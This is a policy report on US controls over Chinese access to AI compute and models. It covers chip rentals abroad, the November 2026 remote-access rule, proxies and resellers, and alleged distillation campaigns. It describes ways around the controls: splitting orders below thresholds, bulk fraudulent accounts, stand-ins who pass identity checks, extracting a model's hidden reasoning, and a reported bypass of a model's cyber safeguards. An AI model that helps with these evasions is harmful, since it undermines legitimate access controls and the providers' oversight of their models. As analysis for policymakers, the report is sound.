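The United States has no way to switch off a smuggled chip, which can work in China for years. When a chip is rented, however, it stays in a building whose owner may need American parts, loans and future chips, so Washington can press the owner to end the lease. A tenant that loses access two years into a seven-year lease loses five years of computing power.

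The first weeks of the November 2026 rule suggest that such pressure has some effect. Rental prices for B300s fell, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). But governments rarely cut access without warning. 황 reports that Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were already trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule appeared. The rule also gave data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and a developer could finish a training run in that time.

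Cutting off access also cannot recover a model that the tenant has already downloaded. Rental is therefore a poor safeguard against a single dangerous model, but a better one if the concern is how much computing power China will have over the next five years. The effect of a cutoff also depends on whether the tenant is training or running models. A company that uses rented chips to answer customers' questions loses that service immediately, while one that has just finished training keeps the model.

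The other advantage of rental is that someone could monitor it. American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from US cloud providers. Tan thinks this may be why Chinese companies prefer operators in third countries. Yet it was reporters who found both Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud and INF Tech's racks in Jakarta. King knows of no provider that tells the US government how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies. Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, but in practice everyone else has seen little of this renting.

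Tan also describes drawbacks of closing the route. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, data centres might turn to Chinese chips, and Washington would no longer be able to use the threat of closure as leverage. He points out that some tenants are small, such as INF Tech, whose 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. This argument is much weaker for a 36,000-chip cluster.

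A ban would probably push some Chinese companies back towards smugglers, as opponents could argue, but smugglers would struggle to replace the largest rentals. A 36,000-chip cluster would need 4,500 eight-chip servers, six times the number in the $170 million Thai order that sellers stopped, and the buyer would have to get them all working together without Nvidia's support. Renting from a data centre in the United States would be more convenient. Tan notes that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, so BIS has few ways to control whom that company serves.

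## The rules that follow the customer across borders

The US has written two rules to control what happens to chips in third countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped how much computing power most countries could import, but BIS never enforced it. The second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has no caps but requires a licence for chips in any foreign country if the chips will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. It also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

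### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. According to Export Compliance Daily, the allies were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries, including Britain, France and Germany. The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China. All other countries were in the middle tier, which put Singapore and Malaysia in the same tier as Poland and Portugal.

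Each country in the middle tier had an allocation of total processing performance (TPP), and the chips that BIS licensed for ordinary buyers there would count against it. A company could get out of the quota by becoming a validated end user, meaning a data-centre owner that BIS has vetted in advance. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the type of status available already depended on where the company had its headquarters. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, with limits on where they put their computing power. Companies from anywhere else outside the bottom tier could apply for "national" status. BIS explained in its guidance that a company with national status would have its own allocation in the host country, separate from the country's. The country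 quota therefore limited chips for buyers that BIS had not vetted, rather than all the chips in a country.

Unlike checks on customers, a quota still works when the customer lies. If a shell company in Kuala Lumpur had obtained a licence with a false end-user statement, its chips would have counted against Malaysia's allocation. That would have left fewer for honest Malaysian buyers and given their government a reason to find out where the chips went.

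But a quota also limits buyers who have nothing to do with China. The American chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the rule imposed worldwide licensing on mainstream products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". It called the approach poorly calibrated and not based on accurate data.

The rule did exempt small orders. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a single recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year under a licence exception. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100,

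26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

The limit for small orders was high. Ten shell companies ordering the maximum of 1,700 H100s each could together have received 17,000 in a year without applying for a licence, and the known smuggling cases suggest that setting up ten shell companies is not difficult. The quota would have been most useful against large buyers, but front companies like those prosecutors describe in Tampa and Thailand could have used the exception.

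### How the 2026 rule treats a data centre

After dropping the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, BIS took a year and a half to replace it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported in November 2026 that the new rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. BIS released the rule on 16 November, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide on applications.

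The rule does not declare that renting out computing power is an export. BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud services therefore survive in part, though the law firm Wiley thinks that the rule materially narrows them. The control instead applies to the hardware. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's reading of the regulatory text, a company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

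1. It exports, reexports or transfers a controlled AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology. Separate high-bandwidth memory chips are outside this control.
2. It has "knowledge" at the time that the item is for use in a data centre, wherever located.
3. The data centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power, directly or indirectly.
4. That computing power will go to or for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country.

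BIS's restrictions apply when the customer is from an arms-embargoed country, even if the data centre is in Osaka or Johor. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, makes an easy mistake in describing them as restrictions on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts, but that exemption does not apply here. If a Japanese company builds a large computing system in which controlled American chips make up a tenth of the value, it still needs a licence to ship the system to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company above the threshold. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by putting the chips in a product so expensive that they made up only a small share of its value.

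**Later changes of use.** An operator may buy chips for local customers and take on a Chinese tenant two years later. This change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though no hardware moves, so the operator needs a licence before it provides the tenant with computing power above the threshold. The requirement applies whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. This is probably the rule's most important extension of the old headquarters test, which depended mainly on who received the chips, not on who used them later.

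**Existing services.** Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording covers the operator's future shipments but does not plainly state that it has broken the law with the chips it already has. An operator with all the hardware it needs for a seven-year lease might accept the risk, although it would have trouble getting spare parts. For goods already on their way when the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

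BIS will review licence applications under the new control case by case, whereas its January rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for chip exports to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, including their operations outside China. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that wants to buy 1,000 H100s should therefore expect a refusal, but a Malaysian operator might get a licence to rent it the same chips. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old one, but the difference in review makes renting easier than buying, at least on paper.

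The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS says that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exclusion could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which depends on recommendations for TikTok and is also one of the largest reported renters of chips for language models. The same chips can run recommender systems and train language models. An operator that doesn't monitor its tenants has to rely on ByteDance to say how it is using the chips, and that use could change within months.

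The rule also covers chips that do not come from Nvidia. Factories and packaging firms already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways they could do so when the chip's designer is from a country that faces a licence requirement. Without such a presumption, a Chinese-owned designer in Singapore could order its own AI chips from a Taiwanese factory instead of renting or smuggling American ones.

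### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s.

Those 330 B200s would fit in 42 ordinary eight-chip servers. Even at the factory price of a newer B300 server, about $69,000 a chip, they would cost only $23 million. The threshold is less than half what one recipient could have bought each year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. The two limits are not directly comparable, however, because the exception covered a recipient's purchases for any permitted purpose, while the new threshold covers computing power provided to customers from embargoed countries.

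Most of the known rentals are far above the threshold of 12 million TPP. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta total about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 45 times the threshold. It is less clear whether the 300 servers in Malaysia, to which four engineers carried data in suitcases, exceeded it. If those servers held 2,400 A100s, at about 5,000 TPP each, their total was almost exactly 12 million TPP. If they held H100s, it was three times as much.

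A customer just below the threshold could still do serious work. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of the peak, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the customer can perform

0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

At that rate it would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. This is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading developers, but fast enough to adapt an existing model or train a smaller one.

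Because TPP measures speed rather than the total amount of computing, the rule on its face covers an operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a weekend but not one that rents it 700 for five years. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the threshold, so the rule will also cover more ordinary businesses.

### Licences for five countries

BIS now generally requires a licence to send an advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the seller has no reason to suspect the customer. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

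The five join countries that were already subject to licence requirements. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restores the earlier requirements for three of the EAR's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. The United Arab Emirates is not among the five, despite its place in the debate about intermediary jurisdictions, because it is already in D:4.

A company can receive chips without the country licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter has to file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption gives American companies an advantage over local ones, since a Malaysian operator must apply for a licence to import what Microsoft can bring in without one. There is a good reason to treat them differently, because US investigators can demand records from a company in Washington State much more easily than from one in Johor. But the reports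 will only help BIS follow the hardware, and won't necessarily reveal who is renting it.

An American company in one of the five countries also remains subject to the data-centre control. For example, Oracle supplies a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses. The cluster's location would not trigger a licence requirement for new chips, but ByteDance's use of it probably would.

The table applies both controls to some simple cases, treating the Diffusion Rule as if it had never existed, as BIS did in practice.

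| Case | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for a Malaysian operator with only local customers | No licence | Licence, because of the country |
| Chips for a US company's data centre in Malaysia with only local customers | No licence | No licence, but reports |
| Chips for the same US company to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Generally no licence | Licence, because of the customer |
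| Chips for a Japanese operator to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Generally no licence | Licence, if the supplier has "knowledge" |
| Chips for a Japanese operator to rent 700 H100s to its only Chinese customer | Generally no licence | No licence |
| Chips for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence, normally refused | Licence |

For the first time, BIS can also attach conditions to most sales to Malaysian operators. It could, for instance, license a sale of 5,000 chips only if the operator agrees to name its tenants every quarter and let inspectors in.

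### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company could split its order, renting 700 H100s from each of several operators to stay below the threshold at each one. To counter this, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule works fairly well against a company training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data and the connection between the sites would count as a link. It works less well against a company running a finished model, since separate sites can serve different users without exchanging data.

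Splitting chips across sites is also much easier for small tenants. INF Tech would need seven unlinked data centres for its Jakarta chips, which a determined company could manage. ByteDance would need about 109 for the 36,000 chips it planned to use in Malaysia.

The effect of the limit also depends on whether BIS counts each Chinese customer separately or adds up all of a data centre's Chinese customers. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. An operator serving ten unrelated Chinese firms with 700 H100s each would need no data-centre licence if BIS counts them separately, but would be nine times over the limit if BIS adds them up. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power as issues that companies should raise before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators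 consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

Data centres and exporters have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but the Megaspeed case shows how little a company register may reveal. Data centre operators now have to investigate their tenants as well, including any reseller that rents a block of chips and sublets them. "Indirect access" covers such an arrangement, but the rule can be enforced only if someone discovers the subletting.

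In September 2025, BIS published a related rule to extend Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, but suspended it within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, BIS generally has to name each subsidiary, and a listed company can set up a new one faster than BIS can amend the list.

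Dealers can move to countries that are not on the list. India is not one of the five listed countries, although C4ADS found restricted chips shipped through it to China. BIS can add a country without an act of Congress, but it has to notice the new route first, and large shipments could get through before it does. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme.

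BIS has therefore also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The threats might do some of what the Diffusion Rule's quotas would have done, since a government that ignores smuggling would put its own companies' supply at risk. But a quota would have applied automatically, while the threats depend on Washington being willing to penalise a friendly country.

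**What the seller knows.** Outside the listed countries, whether the rules apply depends on "knowledge". A supplier several sales removed from the tenant may have none, especially if the operator lies about its customers. If the use later changes, the duty to apply for a licence falls on the foreign operator, which knows most about the change and has the most to lose by reporting it.

The country licence deals with this problem better. If the large buyer in the Super Micro case was in one of the five countries, its orders would now go to BIS before shipment, and officials could ask why one company needed $2.5 billion worth of servers. The Thai orders would also need licences, which BIS could refuse because a chip designer had tried and failed to verify the end user. But officials can be deceived too, as allegedly happened when a Commerce Department inspector was shown dummy servers. BIS will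 also need far more people than the single export control officer it once had for the region, because most advanced chip sales to four of Southeast Asia's main markets now need its approval.

### The argument over past rentals

BIS writes in the rule's preamble that a licence was already required to ship advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. How far BIS's claims about past deployments might go, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, may depend on how "for" is read. A narrow reading covers chips that a Chinese company receives, while a broad one could include chips that a Malaysian operator bought to fill a Chinese tenant's racks.

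The narrow reading has better support. It fits BIS's advisory opinions, and Nvidia relied on it publicly when it defended ByteDance's plans in Malaysia. It would also be strange for BIS to create a new control, with a threshold and a 90-day transition, if the rentals had been illegal all along. BIS could reply that some deployments were different, for example because the chips supported military intelligence or the supposed operator was a front for its tenant. Those deployments would have violated the old rules, but they are not typical rentals.

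The dispute could undermine the 90-day deadline. To apply for a licence, an operator has to tell BIS which Chinese companies use its chips and how many. If it fears that BIS regards past rentals to those companies as violations, it may see applying as admitting to them, and may prefer to drop the companies quietly or keep renting to them without a licence in the hope of avoiding penalties. BIS could fix this by promising not to penalise past rentals that an operator discloses in full, unless they involved fraud or a military user.

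Industry also objected to how BIS made the rule. According to Johnson, the 132-page rule took effect without prior notice and comment, under powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Advance notice would have let companies point out problems with the threshold, but it would also have given Chinese tenants and their suppliers two months to bring in more hardware.

### Nvidia's halt and other early effects

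Nvidia had begun to restrict its cloud customers shortly before the rule appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. For any large operator, this requirement is far looser than BIS's threshold. If revenue is proportional to computing power, a provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's requirement. Those chips total about 77 million TPP, more than six times BIS's limit.

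A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. Brazil was not among the countries named.

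The halt goes further than the rule, which allows shipments with a licence and exempts American companies from the country requirement. The precaution is understandable because the new requirements applied from the day of publication, and a supplier can't easily recover a server shipped by mistake. Nvidia also seems to have learned from Megaspeed, which received large shipments of GB300s months after Nvidia says it cut the company off. This time Nvidia also gave instructions to the server builders.

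The halt so far provides little evidence about leakage. It keeps new chips out of Southeast Asia, including chips for hospitals, banks and universities with no connection to China, but does not affect chips already installed there. Existing providers have until February to obtain a licence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026), so Chinese tenants could still be using the same clusters in the meantime. The number of applications BIS receives by then, and the number it grants, will be much better evidence of what the rule has changed.

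### Bills in Congress

The rule leaves a gap within the United States, where a Chinese developer can still rent chips that an American company has bought and installed in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would address this gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, even when nothing is shipped.

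The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Supporters can point to how easy renting has been. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access to powerful chips "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, and expects that controlling it would require cloud providers to check customers much as banks do. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but warns that it would also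 limit US AI development. The same concern applies to a companion proposal, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, which would let BIS control exports of certain AI systems.

The access bill's cost to American providers would depend on where BIS set the threshold. If BIS kept it at 12 million TPP, a provider would need to investigate only customers that rent hundreds of advanced chips at once, most of which it presumably knows already. A much lower threshold would also cover start-ups and university laboratories, whose accounts are far more numerous and each bring in too little money to justify a long investigation.

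## Reaching restricted AI models through third countries

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia still has to train or install a model before the chips are useful. With an account at a leading AI company, it can start using a model within minutes, and the provider has already paid to train it. The customer needs no traceable hardware, so this use doesn't appear in estimates of China's computing power. The third country may be only a billing address or the location of a server that relays messages.

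The provider can close the account at any time, but the customer keeps the answers and can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

### Who may have an account

Providers publish lists of the countries they serve. OpenAI's products and those of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, are unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). RTÉ names Russia, North Korea and Iran among the other countries that Anthropic excludes.

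A Chinese company can get around a list of excluded countries by signing up through an office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that companies were doing this and added an ownership test. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled from an excluded country through ownership, wherever it operates. That includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

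The test resembles BIS's headquarters test for chips. It would exclude Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, but Anthropic would have as much trouble as a chip seller in tracing ownership as opaque as Megaspeed's.

Anthropic gives security reasons for the ban, chiefly that China can compel its companies to share data and help its intelligence services. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Its terms for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) forbade all customers, not just Chinese ones, to train competing models without approval. OpenAI has a similar restriction. But distillation itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) points out. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

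### Two short-lived government controls

The US government has twice tried to control advanced models directly. The first attempt was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies would in principle have needed a licence to send these weights to anyone abroad. BIS reasoned that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that each export increased the risk of theft.

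Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS abandoned it that month. Removing the category in November 2026 does not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it leaves the companies that own the weights largely responsible for securing copies held abroad.

The second control did reach users. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls that required the company to cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers' automated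 work stopped mid-task and companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The US government has otherwise relied on warnings and cooperation in 2026. Caixin Global reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June told agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. In July, US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved the harsher step of putting the developer DeepSeek on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

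### Resellers, proxies and cloud marketplaces

A user who can't get an account can borrow or buy access through someone else's. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) draws on research by Zilan Qian to describe the supply chain for this access. Some firms open accounts in bulk, some get them past identity checks and some take payment through Chinese payment systems. Proxy services, which the trade calls transfer stations, then forward customers' requests to the provider and hide where they came from. The customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies.

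Services that offer indirect access to restricted models charge as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. They use up free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of three such services, found evidence that some of their connections did not lead to the model advertised. A customer who pays for Claude may be getting a cheap Chinese model, so a count of these services' customers would overstate how many people in China reach American models.

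Cloud marketplaces put another company between the developer and the user. Anthropic's 2024 terms applied its country list to customers who bought Claude through Google, but Google was better placed to know who those customers were. In September 2026 three US agencies described requests that passed through cloud providers and third-party aggregators, some of which removed identifying information. Aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through one connection, are also useful to honest customers.

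### How answers become training data

To copy a skill from a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions that require the skill, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used a second OpenAI model to translate the answers, then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

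A developer can also have the stronger model grade answers from the developer's own model, then use the grades as rewards in further training. The most valuable material is often the reasoning behind an answer, which providers usually hide. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways of extracting this reasoning but notes that each has harmless uses. For example, a teacher might ask a model to explain its marking.

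Distillation does not replace the first stage of training, in which a large model learns from trillions of words or word fragments. The developer still needs chips for that stage and for training on the collected answers. Anthropic therefore argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls.

### The alleged campaigns

The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to senators, it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

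| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. DeepSeek's total is the smallest in the table but still thirty times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers used. A developer may also throw away most answers instead of training on them.

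Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, or 45 days. If the traffic was spread evenly, each account sent

28,800,000 ÷ 45 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 26 requests a day.

A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a limit on requests per account would have missed the campaign unless it was low enough to annoy ordinary customers. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts instead.

Anthropic says it linked February's three cases to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of them to specific researchers. Information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half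 its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also used network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

Evidence of this kind can show fairly well that a company's staff used Claude, but it is weaker evidence of what they used it for, because engineers at Chinese technology companies also use Claude to write ordinary software. Repetitive requests across hundreds of accounts are hard to explain as ordinary software work, but Anthropic has not published the requests. The traffic is even harder to sort when a proxy service mixes it with other customers' requests. Anthropic found one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

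OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. It wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that masked their source. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* also quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work.

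In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further, naming the four companies in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI and calling distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying it was "likely" aware of the campaigns but not alleging that it directed them.

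### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and none of the six companies in the September advisory replied to The Next Web. China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to the accusations. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) calls them baseless, without legal backing and a double standard, arguing that American companies have also distilled Chinese models. The ministry adds that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

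The release dates allow a partial test of that last argument. According to Caixin Global, the US agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's release date as 16 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of public access to Fable 5 before then. At the pace of Alibaba's alleged campaign, 640,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected more than 11 million, plenty for the last stage of training. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have done most of its training before Fable 5 came out. The ministry is right that Fable 5 can't explain the whole model, but the dates do not rule out that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to improve K3 late in training.

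Outsiders have confirmed that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but not the size of the secret campaigns. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In published papers, researchers at Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan described using OpenAI's models in this way. But people who publish their methods are unlikely to be the ones using false accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, describes Anthropic's figures as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified.

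An auditor acceptable to both sides could examine a sample of the requests and account records. A provider could also put rare, harmless mistakes into its answers to suspected distillers and see whether the same mistakes turned up in a rival's next model. If the rival published its weights, anyone could repeat the test.

There is no agreement on how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November. It cites one anonymous source who said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible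 for delaying the model, and that new restrictions on computing power could delay it into 2027. If the source is right, losing access to either distillation or computing power would slow Z.AI down.

### What each control catches

| Control | Catches | Misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Individuals who sign up as themselves | Forged papers, paid stand-ins | Less privacy, and no access for people without the right documents |
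| Ownership checks | Subsidiaries that apply in their own name | Front companies, proxy services | Paperwork, and a ban on harmless firms with Chinese owners |
| Usage monitoring | Coordinated, repetitive requests | Answers collected by ordinary users | Less privacy, and wrongly blocked accounts |
| Limits on the strongest models | Everyone the provider has not vetted | Leaks from vetted users | Most of them go without |

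Qian's ChinaTalk article *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* finds that each new layer of identity checks, including live biometric checks, has led to a new way around it. According to Uren, agents have travelled to poor countries to recruit people who will pass the checks in person. This is expensive for someone who wants one account, but a reseller can spread the cost over many customers.

Ownership checks are more useful against large companies, which have more to lose. Alibaba is listed in New York and would probably not want to lie about owning a subsidiary. But the ownership test doesn't cover a proxy service run by people with no connection to Alibaba.

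Monitoring is based on behaviour, so it can work even if the account name is false, but it can't detect a request that really is ordinary. Some transfer stations sell logs of their customers' questions and answers to Chinese model developers, so a student who asks Claude for help with a program may be producing training data without knowing it. The developer never contacts Anthropic, and no analysis of the traffic could trace the data to the developer.

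Monitoring also flags honest customers, and because fraudulent accounts are rare, it can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. If 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, a test that detects 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. Honest customers can at least complain if the provider blocks their accounts. The US agencies instead suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, without telling them. As The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers and have no way to know. Planting harmless mistakes to identify a copier would harm honest customers much less than making the answers generally worse.

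Limits on the strongest models are the hardest to evade. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A developer can properly investigate a few hundred organisations. Restricting every advanced model this way would repeat the June shutdown. Uren thinks the shutdown probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because almost nobody could use the models. Limiting access to trusted partners makes most sense for the few models whose misuse could do exceptional harm.

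### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the models without an account. No provider can check who is using them or withdraw them. SCSP scores one such model, Kimi K3, at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, compared with 163 for Fable 5. For translation, homework or routine office work, a user in China loses little by not having Claude.

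Many people in China still go to some trouble to use restricted models. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers there preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Grey-market purchases are weaker evidence of this preference because they are discounted, but the resellers have stayed in business despite free alternatives.

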